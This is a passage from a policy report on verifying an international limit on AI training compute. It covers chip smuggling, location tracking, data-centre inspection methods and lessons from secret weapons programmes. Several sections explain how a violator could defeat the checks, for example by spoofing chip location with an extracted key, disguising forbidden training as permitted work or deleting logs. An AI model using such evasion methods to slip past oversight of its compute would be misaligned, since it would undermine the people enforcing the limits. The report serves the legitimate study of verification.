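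A stock check can expose this kind of diversion. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, but under a treaty a gap of that size would justify demanding an explanation.

The legal response has been slow. In October 2026, American authorities arrested Greg Lui, a Californian businessman accused of sending $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). At eight chips per server, those 216 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four and a half months. The arrest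 came at least 21 months after the last alleged shipment. Prosecutors need proof that would convince a jury, and officials may have known about the shipments much earlier. An inspectorate could act on weaker evidence, but it would have to act much sooner.

In May 2026 the US Senate passed a chip-smuggling bill that would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines resulting from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. The bill then went to the House of Representatives.

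Whether the export controls have failed depends on their purpose. If America wants to keep a lead, it can tolerate losing 3% of the world's chips, or 660,000 H100-equivalents, to smugglers. A prohibition would have to allow far less smuggling, because that is about 2,000 times as many chips as a violator needs for a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The controls were also harder to enforce than a treaty would be in one respect, because selling smuggled chips is legal inside China and China had never agreed to stop the trade. A Chinese government that had signed a treaty would be obliged to close the dealers down, and foreign inspectors could check whether it had. But the known smugglers were mostly businesses looking for a profit, whereas a government running a secret programme could give smugglers better forged papers and protect them from the police.

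### Licences, rented chips and Chinese production

The US government has repeatedly changed which AI chips it lets China buy. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the earlier controls. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20, and in July it lifted the restriction. China then restricted imports of the H20. In December, President Trump decided to allow sales of the stronger H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for approving them case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggling up to then.

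In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would tighten controls by requiring export licences, over the objections of Trump's AI adviser, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By November Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A treaty would make such reversals harder, since a party could not sell controlled chips to an outsider just because its president had changed his mind. But the treaty's negotiators would face the same commercial and political pressures.

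Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which requires only an internet connection, so they don't have to smuggle servers. In April 2026, Epoch AI described this as generally permitted if the customer passed checks on intended use and sanctions. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule that begins to block Chinese firms from renting clusters capable of training advanced models. A chip register would therefore need to record who uses each large cluster as well as who owns it. Cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities, and someone would have to verify that they did so.

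China's own production is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It expects that figure to fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Export controls on memory and manufacturing equipment seem to have worked better than those on finished chips, probably because the equipment is much harder to smuggle and far fewer companies make it. Huawei's chips are still a disproportionate problem for an enforcer, because American officials can ask Nvidia for its sales records but would learn about Huawei's production only from Chinese records, inspectors or spies.

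### Making chips report their location

By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring checks on where exported chips end up. Anonymous sources told Eastland that senior lawmakers had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. The bill had not yet become law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Two companion measures would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

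The Chip Security Act may not require location tracking. The version that a House committee passed in March would require each exported chip to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. The definition includes software, hardware and "periodic on-site audits", according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, sensibly objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive.

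The most demanding option is for each chip to answer signals from servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Delays can only make a chip look further away than it is.

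The chip signs its answers with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider the key the main weakness, because a smuggler who extracted it could leave a small device in Kuala Lumpur to answer in the chip's place while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Unplugging the chip instead would alert the authorities, because the answers would stop.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed the interview and noted that Nvidia had put nothing in writing. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that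 specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt software that can track its chips for government audits.

Tracking chips now looks feasible, at least for new chips whose owners don't tamper with the software. Tracking that a hostile government can't defeat is harder, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to require better chip security. The American law would apply only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, but a prohibition would also have to cover chips inside the United States, where Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up.

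### Checks inside a declared data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out how the chips are being used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into confirming that the operator has accurately described the work it declared and confirming that the chips did no other work.

The simplest approach is to send inspectors, who can count chips, install cameras that reveal tampering, and return without warning. Scher and Thiergart judge that governments could begin such visits immediately. Inspectors walking through a data centre can confirm that no chips are missing, but they cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model.

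Power meters and network taps give some indication of how AI chips are being used. The meters record how hard the chips are working, and the taps copy the data that passes between them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify the work if a government tried to disguise it. They are more hopeful if inspectors can first compare the readings with the code.

Inspectors can also make forbidden work impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. Suppose each group runs a model with 100 billion weights. At 40% utilisation, it produces about 256,000 word fragments a second, or only about one megabyte of data. To train a model of that size together, the groups would have to exchange updates to its weights. One full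 update is about 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send at a megabyte a second, and a training run normally needs thousands of updates. Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, so inspectors would need to review the limit as methods improved.

Inspectors can combine these measurements to work out how the chips were used. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or just under 10% of the total. If inspectors can verify how more than 90% of the month's chip-hours were used, too few remain for the forbidden run. The operator could spread the run over several months, so inspectors have to keep a running total of unverified chip-hours.

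### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check the account by repeating some of the work. The operator keeps a log that divides everything the chips did into segments, and saves the code, data and results for each one. Inspectors choose segments at random, rerun them on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results.

They do not need to repeat much. Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments is illicit and inspectors re-run *n* of them. The chance that one randomly chosen segment is innocent is 1 − *f*, and the chance that all *n* are innocent is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one illicit segment is therefore:

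1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the operator hides the forbidden run in one month's work, about one segment in ten is illicit, so *f* is 0.1. Re-running 29 segments gives a 95% chance of catching at least one illicit segment. If each segment is an hour's work by 128 chips, a trusted cluster of 128 chips can re-run all 29 in 29 hours. The inspectors repeat 0.05% of the month's work.

An operator would gain very little by spreading the run over a year if inspections continued. Only about 0.8% of the segments would then be illicit, so a single sample of 29 would have a 21% chance of including one. But inspectors who checked 29 segments every month would have a 75% chance of catching the operator halfway through the run, and a 94% chance by the end of the year, when they would have checked 348.

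The calculation assumes that:

- the log covers everything the chips did, since inspectors cannot draw a segment that the operator has left out;
- the operator cannot alter the log after learning which segments the inspectors have chosen;
- every segment is equally likely to be chosen, and the sample is a small part of the whole;
- inspectors always recognise an illicit segment when they re-run it.

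Power meters help with the first assumption, because unlogged work still uses electricity. The last assumption is the weakest. If inspectors recognised each illicit segment only half the time, independently of the others, checking 29 segments would give them a 77% chance of catching at least one, instead of 95%. But the errors may not be independent, because an operator who finds a way to make forbidden training look like permitted work can use the same disguise in every segment. A larger sample would not help then. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved research problem.

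Inspectors may also accuse honest operators. AI chips do not always give the same result twice, because small differences in the order of calculations change the rounding. If 1% of innocent segments failed to match, a sample of 29 would produce at least one false alarm about 25% of the time. Inspectors would have to allow small differences, and a violator might be able to hide something within them.

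### Which checks are ready

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research before anyone could use them. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but warned that governments could probably get round the methods based on chips and sensors until researchers made substantial progress. The table combines the two assessments.

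| Check | Readiness | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Usable now | Governments must grant access |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Usable with little preparation | Staff may be loyal to the violator or lie well |
| Limits on connections between chips | Probably needs minor changes to existing technology | New training methods may need less data exchange |
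| Power meters and other sensors | Needs research | Nobody can yet predict reliably how much power a given job should use |
| Network taps | Needs research | Inspectors must prove that the traffic matches the declared work and nothing else; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Re-running a sample | Needs research | Both sides must trust the same computer, and violators may disguise their work |
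| Security features inside the chip | Needs years of work | Many existing chips may need replacing, and the buyer may not trust the maker |

One proposed device that might be ready sooner than most is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

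According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Harack's 2025 report on verification also combines inspectors, cameras, devices inside and outside the chips, and surprise inspections. Using several methods is a sensible precaution while most of the technology is unfinished, because a violator would have to defeat several unrelated checks.

If the other checks leave doubt, inspectors can ask for the chips to be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this option when they argue that governments could already control declared facilities. With all the chips in monitored buildings, an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point, and inspectors can easily confirm that the chips remain off. This needs no new technology, but it would stop all the site's permitted work because of a suspicion that might be wrong, so governments would hesitate to use it.

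Shutdown also requires the host government's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after someone detected a violation. Their conclusion that declared facilities are controllable therefore holds for a government willing to let foreigners turn off its data centres. If a government refused, everyone would know at once, which is better than an undetected breach, but the chips would keep running.

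### Protecting secrets during inspections

An AI data centre holds model weights that may have cost billions of dollars to produce, as well as customers' private data and perhaps military plans. Inspectors with full access can find violations, but they can also steal secrets. A company could then lose its lead to a foreign competitor, and inspections under the agreement could spread the AI systems they are supposed to control.

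Some checks reveal little confidential information. Counting chips, measuring power and limiting connections do not require inspectors to read any code. Location signals can show which country a chip is in without giving its exact address.

Re-running work is much more intrusive, because the inspectors' computer has to process the operator's code and data. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides guard and inspect, so that neither can secretly copy what is on them. Each cluster would report only whether the results matched. Building one that the American and Chinese governments both trusted would be difficult, since each would suspect the other of tampering with the hardware.

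Another option is confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's recent chips that runs a program in a sealed part of the machine. Even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read what is inside. Two governments could agree on a test program, load a secret model into the sealed area and receive only the test result. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand a well-funded government that has physical access to them. China would also have to trust an American company's design. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the finished hardware and comparing it with a published design, but they list this too as an open research problem.

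If inspectors can disable chips remotely, whoever controls the command could use it as a weapon and shut down another country's data centres during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any remote shutdown. They would also restrict verification to work that uses thousands of chips for months, which would keep inspectors out of most ordinary companies and universities. Under MIRI's lower limit of 16 chips, many of those organisations would have to admit inspectors.

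Governments will probably want to exempt their military data centres altogether. That would leave a large loophole in the agreement, because an exempt site with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. A narrower exemption might let the military keep its code secret but still let inspectors count the chips and check that the connections between them are too slow for training.

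## What past secret weapons programmes show about detection

Inspectors can only check a data centre if they know it exists. A government that wants to break a ban will probably build a secret one, as governments have done with biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Those programmes show how large a secret project can become, how long it can last and how outsiders usually find out.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

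The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it gives nobody the right to inspect. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention while starting a massive expansion of a programme it had run since the 1920s, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, in which the Federation of American Scientists introduces a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas.

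Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an agency that Moscow founded in 1973 and presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress drawing on interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across Biopreparat and three ministries, as well as a large military testing site. FAS's *Biological Weapons* puts the programme's peak staff at 25,000 to 32,000. About half of Biopreparat's employees worked on cures and antidotes, so the agency could point to real medical research.

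In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Emigrants brought the story to the West within months, and in March 1980 the American government asked Moscow to explain. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax did occur in the region's livestock, and some respected Western scientists found the explanation plausible, but nobody from outside could go and check it.

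In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted that the military was responsible. American and Russian scientists then worked out where the victims had been on the day of the release, and found that most had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the plant. They used simple methods, mainly interviews, local records and weather data, but the outside scientists had to wait 13 years for access.

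The accident gave foreign governments good reason to suspect a breach, but they knew little about the programme's size until people who had worked in it defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected in 1992 with more details. Chas (2022) also dates knowledge of the programme's full extent to defections.

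The Soviet Union had therefore been breaking the convention for 17 years, from when it signed, before outsiders had a roughly accurate picture of the programme. By then it had possessed working weapons for years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* says the violation lasted nearly two decades, so the programme continued even after it was exposed.

### Iraq's secret work beside inspected buildings

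Inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear sites in the 1980s but missed the weapons programme. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). About twice a year, IAEA inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and confirmed that the declared reactor fuel was still there. Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors had no right to enter.

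Iraq began working on nuclear weapons in earnest after Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981. One of its main methods used giant magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used the same technique in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, and Western analysts were not looking for it. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War air campaign opened in January 1991, but UN inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

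Iraq's defeat led to the discovery because the Security Council then demanded that Iraq give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors access to any site, declared or not. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described the magnets, and inspectors photographed some of them on trucks as Iraqi soldiers tried to move them away. Laboratories found traces of enrichment in samples from Iraqi equipment, which disproved several of Iraq's cover stories. In September 1991, inspectors seized documents about the weapon's design.

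Iraq had not finished a bomb, but foreign intelligence and routine inspections had done little to stop it. If Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait, the programme would have continued, and it is unclear who would have found it.

The inspectors were following rules that governments had written for a narrower purpose. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), a review of how well nuclear inspections have worked, explains that negotiators designed the standard agreements to cover the material states had declared, not to find secret plants. Experts cited in the review say the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find those plants, and thought that few states could build a complete production line on their own.

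Within those limits, the checks worked well. The IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting when the most sensitive material is diverted. It inspects sites every month, every three months or every year, depending on the material, so that it should notice a theft before anyone can turn the material into a weapon. In about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to take a bomb's worth of material from an inspected site. States that wanted a bomb built other sites. Iran, Libya and Syria did this too, and the standard inspections missed those sites.

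After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors request access to almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice. Allison and Herzog (2025) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that detection has tended to improve in bursts after such crises.

### How Iran's enrichment sites became known

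In 1985 Iran began secret work on centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that the government was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. American researchers then used satellite images to identify the site as an enrichment plant. Many observers suspect that a foreign intelligence service supplied the exiles' information, and American officials said they already knew about the site.

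Building Natanz in secret was not clearly a breach, because Iran's arrangement with the IAEA at the time required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The clearer violation was at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium without telling the inspectors. When inspectors asked to take samples there in 2003, Iran stalled for months and renovated the building, but the samples still contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran blamed contaminated parts bought abroad, which contradicted its original claim to have developed its centrifuges without foreign help. Later evidence largely supported the contamination explanation.

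Iran also built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, and four days later the American, British and French leaders announced the discovery together. American officials said their agencies had been watching the site for years, and that Iran had disclosed it only after learning it had been discovered. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, but none were running when Iran disclosed it.

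In both cases a tip came first, and inspectors then established facts that other governments could accept. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, told MIT News that traditional intelligence had provided the most powerful insights into Iran's programme. The inspectors still mattered, because an intelligence agency that accuses a foreign rival has an obvious motive and usually cannot publish its evidence. The 2023 review reports that inspectors later used the Additional Protocol to sample three more suspected sites in Iran, at least some of which foreign governments had told them about. They found man-made uranium particles at all three, and Iran struggled to explain them.

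A country can also openly take steps, such as restricting inspectors' access, that make a later breach harder to detect. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, Iran stopped sharing recorded data from its centrifuge factories in February 2021 and made the IAEA remove its monitoring equipment there in June 2022. Meanwhile, it stockpiled uranium enriched to 60%, which takes more than 90% of the work needed to produce weapons-grade material. A secret plant starting from that stock could be roughly a tenth of the size of one starting from natural uranium, which would make it easier to hide.

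### The false alarm of 2002 and 2003

American intelligence missed Iraq's real programme in the 1980s and later reported one that did not exist. In October 2002, the agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, but the main judgement did not change.

Much of the evidence that Iraq had secret weapons programmes was wrong or ambiguous. Most US intelligence agencies believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were parts for centrifuges, but Iraq wanted them for rockets. An Iraqi exile with the codename Curveball told German intelligence about mobile germ-weapon laboratories, which he later admitted inventing. Defectors had exposed the Soviet biological programme, but defectors may also have reasons to lie, such as wanting asylum, money or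 a war.

The agencies also had reasons for their suspicion, because Iraq was behaving much like a government with something to hide. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German intelligence, points out that Iraq had deceived inspectors before and was not cooperating fully with them at the time. Iraq also kept its capabilities unclear to deter Iran.

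Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By 7 March 2003, the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American-led invasion began less than two weeks later. An American team then searched for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

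The Iraq War lasted more than eight years. It killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and cost the American government more than $800 billion. Mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons programmes helped cause the war by supplying the public argument for it, though some American officials wanted to remove Saddam Hussein in any case. The mistake also made other governments less willing to accept American warnings afterwards. Any scheme that relies on intelligence tips to find secret AI projects will have to overcome that distrust.

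Overestimating a weapons programme, as intelligence agencies did with Iraq in 2003, is also an unusual mistake. Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher who compared American, British and German assessments of nuclear programmes during the Cold War, wrote in Good Authority that since the 1960s agencies had underestimated a programme ten times as often as they had overestimated one. An agency that demanded more proof to avoid another Iraq would probably underestimate programmes even more often.

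### The Manhattan Project and the Soviet bomb

The American project to build the atomic bomb broke no treaty, but it shows that a government can keep a secret from its own people without keeping it from a rival. The project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Most of these workers and all but a few members of Congress did not know what the project was making. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

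Soviet intelligence knew about the American atomic bomb project years before it became public. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he took this as a sign of secret work. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, later passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviets. Neither knew the other was spying, so Soviet scientists could compare the two versions and be more confident that neither was a trick. Soviet agents obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material in total. American and British investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, with the help of decrypted Soviet cables.

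The United States knew far less about the Soviet project. American intelligence agencies considered 1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and Truman thought they would never build one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. An American aircraft detected radioactive dust from the explosion a few days later, but by then the Soviet Union already had a working weapon.

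Part of the difference is political. Many of the Soviet Union's best sources were communists who volunteered, and the United States had no comparable group of sympathisers inside Soviet laboratories. Soviet scientists also had far fewer opportunities to meet foreigners. How easily a secret project leaks therefore depends partly on which country runs it and why its staff might talk.

### How often hidden programmes succeed

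The nearest thing to a base rate comes from Vipin Narang, an MIT political scientist who classified the strategies states have used to seek nuclear weapons. Of the ten states that tried to build the bomb in secret, only South Africa succeeded, according to NDU Press's 2024 review of his book *Seeking the Bomb*. Narang puts states that a larger ally protected while they built their weapons in a separate category. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* lists these as Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Those three also worked in secret for long periods, so including them would raise the success rate.

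One success in ten cases is too little data to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if the ten were a random sample of all possible secret programmes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 45%. They are not a random sample, since several were run by American allies or relatively poor countries, and none by a country with the resources of the United States, China or the Soviet Union.

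In 1977, a Soviet satellite also photographed a test site that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari desert, and pressure from several governments made South Africa abandon the test. It later built six bombs, dismantled them, and disclosed their existence in March 1993. Narang explains in Space War's *A look at how countries go nuclear and why some do not* that American intelligence did not have "good eyes on the program", partly because the country was in the Southern Hemisphere.

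Narang's count shows how hidden programmes ended, but not how long they stayed hidden, and there appears to be no systematic study of that. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) provides a good starting point. Its dataset covers 253 plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium between 1939 and 2012, gives their dates of construction and operation, and marks those that states may have built in secret. A researcher could add the date on which foreigners discovered each marked plant.

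The best-known cases give a rough idea in the meantime. Historians disagree by a year or two about some of the starting dates.

| Secret programme | Period hidden | Years | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1972–1989 | 17 | A senior scientist defected |
| Iraqi enrichment | 1982–1991 | 9 | Defeat in war, a defector and new inspections |
| Iranian centrifuges | 1985–2002 | 17 | An exile group's announcement |
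| Iran's Fordow plant | 2006–2009 | 3 | Foreign intelligence, then Iran's letter to the IAEA |
| Libyan centrifuges | 1995–2003 | 8 | Intelligence on Libya's suppliers, then Libya's own admission |
| Syrian reactor | 2001–2007 | 6 | Israeli intelligence, then an air strike |
| South African bombs | 1977–1993 | 16 | The president's announcement |

The median is nine years. Governments often knew before the public did, as American officials say they did with Natanz and Fordow, so an enforcer with good intelligence could have acted sooner than the table suggests. But the table leaves out any programme that nobody has found.

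Narang's count has the same gap. If one more state had secretly built a bomb and never disclosed it, the success rate would be two in eleven, or 18%. With three such states, it would be four in thirteen, or 31%. Undiscovered programmes that failed would lower the success rate, but they would also show that secrets are easier to keep than the known cases suggest.

Probably very few successful nuclear weapons programmes remain unknown. The 2023 review argues that states usually want a bomb for deterrence or prestige, and a secret bomb provides neither. Later governments also tend to reveal what earlier ones hid. This reasoning is weaker for weapons that a state gains nothing by displaying. The Soviet Union never announced its biological weapons, and without Pasechnik the West might have kept believing the programme was a tenth of its true size.

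Some researchers have measured how often intelligence assessments were right, rather than how quickly agencies noticed a programme. Bollfrass found that American and British assessments were correct well over 90% of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Miller (2021) found that American predictions improved greatly between the late 1950s and the 1960s, which he attributes to learning from early failures. These results are encouraging, but an agency can be right in most years by reporting that a country is not building a bomb, and still miss the year in which it starts.

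In 1969 British intelligence judged an Indian nuclear weapons programme unlikely within five years. It promised ministers six months' warning of a test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground test. India exploded a device underground in May 1974, and ministers had received no such warning. British intelligence had correctly added that India could probably conceal preparations for a mere demonstration, but this caveat was of little use to anyone who had relied on the promise.

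### People, sensors and inspection rights

Sensors detect some kinds of plant well and others poorly. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* compares two ways of making enough material for about ten bombs a year. A reactor that produces the plutonium gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, which infrared satellites can detect. A centrifuge plant of the same capacity covers about 10,000 square metres and uses around 300 kilowatts, like many commercial buildings. The 320-chip cluster that could break MIRI's limit in 90 days would use somewhat more power than the centrifuge plant.

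Air sampling can detect some kinds of nuclear plant but miss others. A plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that detectors could pick up more than 100 kilometres downwind, but a well-run centrifuge plant releases almost nothing. Kemp's review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, concludes that nobody has yet deployed a robust system of environmental detection, partly because of cost and partly because simple countermeasures can defeat it.

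A secret programme cannot do without people, though, and any of them may talk. South Africa's bomb project employed about 1,000 people in total and no more than 300 at a time, and the National Academies estimate that even an experienced state would need several hundred. Suppose that each of *n* people has the same small chance *p* of exposing the project in any year, independently of the others. The chance that the secret survives for *t* years is:

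(1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ

If each of 300 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a secret each year, the secret has only a 5% chance of lasting ten years. The Soviet case shows how much this result depends on *p*, the yearly chance of exposure per person. If the biological programme employed 12,500 people on average, half the lower estimate of its peak, they worked more than 200,000 person-years between 1972 and Pasechnik's defection. At a rate of one exposure per 200,000 person-years, a project of 300 people would have a 98.5% chance of staying secret for ten years.

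The Soviet figure is rough, and it ignores smaller leaks such as the emigrants' stories about Sverdlovsk. But it shows that size alone will not expose a programme quickly if the state can stop its scientists from travelling and keep most of them from knowing about the whole programme. An enforcer therefore has to raise the chance that someone talks. The National Academies suggest confidential interviews by inspectors, and laws that require citizens to report violations to an international body and protect those who do. A government that intends to cheat would be unlikely to enforce such laws, but it could not be sure that every employee would ignore them.

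Inspection rights help even when someone else discovers the programme. Inspectors can follow up tips, and a government that cheats has to keep its false story consistent. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, for hospital treatment rooms. But the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed the suspected reactor. In North Korea, the first inspections in 1992 showed that the government had produced more plutonium than it admitted. Bollfrass also found that intelligence tended to be more accurate where inspections were stricter.

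It is still uncertain how well broad inspection rights deter a state determined to cheat. The 2023 review reports no known case of a state trying to build or run a secret plant for making bomb material while the Additional Protocol was in force there, but governments that planned to cheat may have refused to sign it. The IAEA is also slow to clear countries of undeclared nuclear activity. In 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol in force.

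Even full cooperation leaves some doubt. After South Africa gave up its bombs, it handed over production records, opened its sites and let inspectors question its staff. The IAEA found no sign of missing uranium, but its calculations had a margin of error of up to 25 kilograms, the amount the agency considers enough for one bomb. The margin is larger for larger programmes. The National Academies estimated that Russia or the United States could hide enough material for several hundred weapons without it showing in the accounts.

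### Discovery before or after success

Outsiders discovered the programmes in Iran, Libya and Syria before any of them had produced a weapon. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a summary of the same review, notes that every secret programme that the standard inspections missed was "discovered or abandoned" before it produced a nuclear weapon. But the abandoned programmes may have stopped because of money, politics or a change of leader, so they can't be used to estimate an enforcer's chance of catching the next one.

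The pattern also does not hold outside the NPT. The Soviet Union had biological weapons for years before Pasechnik defected, and South Africa had dismantled its bombs before it revealed them. American intelligence expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came. Iraq partly fits the pattern, because the war that exposed its programme also interrupted it.

Enforcers in the nuclear cases often had time to act because enriching uranium is slow. Iran had worked on centrifuges for 17 years before the exiles' announcement and still had no bomb. If it had needed only five years to build one, the announcement would have come 12 years too late. A Wilson Center study of intelligence on Israel's programme argues that early discovery allows a wider choice of responses, but even an early warning may not be enough. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration in 1992, and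 it still tested a bomb in 2006.

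## Looking for a secret state AI programme

An undeclared data centre is less suspicious than an undeclared centrifuge plant. Centrifuge plants have very few innocent uses, while companies, universities and governments all run data centres for ordinary reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts. A government could pass off a secret AI programme as a cloud company. Biological weapons programmes can be disguised in a similar way. The Soviet Union developed its biological weapons inside an agency that also did real medical research.

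AI work leaves no physical residue. Inspectors found uranium particles at an Iranian workshop even after Iran had renovated it, but a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. If the owner has deleted the logs, inspectors who arrive a month after the training may have nothing to test.

A trained model is also much easier to move than enriched uranium. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. A state that loses its enriched uranium must spend years making more, but closing a data centre doesn't get rid of a model that somebody has already copied. An enforcer therefore needs to find the programme before it succeeds.

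In other ways, AI is harder to hide than biological weapons. A biological weapons programme can grow what it needs from a small sample, using equipment that many companies sell. A large AI programme needs thousands of chips, which only a handful of factories make, and electricity to run them day and night.

### What a secret programme would need

Chips leave the best records, though these are less useful if a government takes chips from its own companies.

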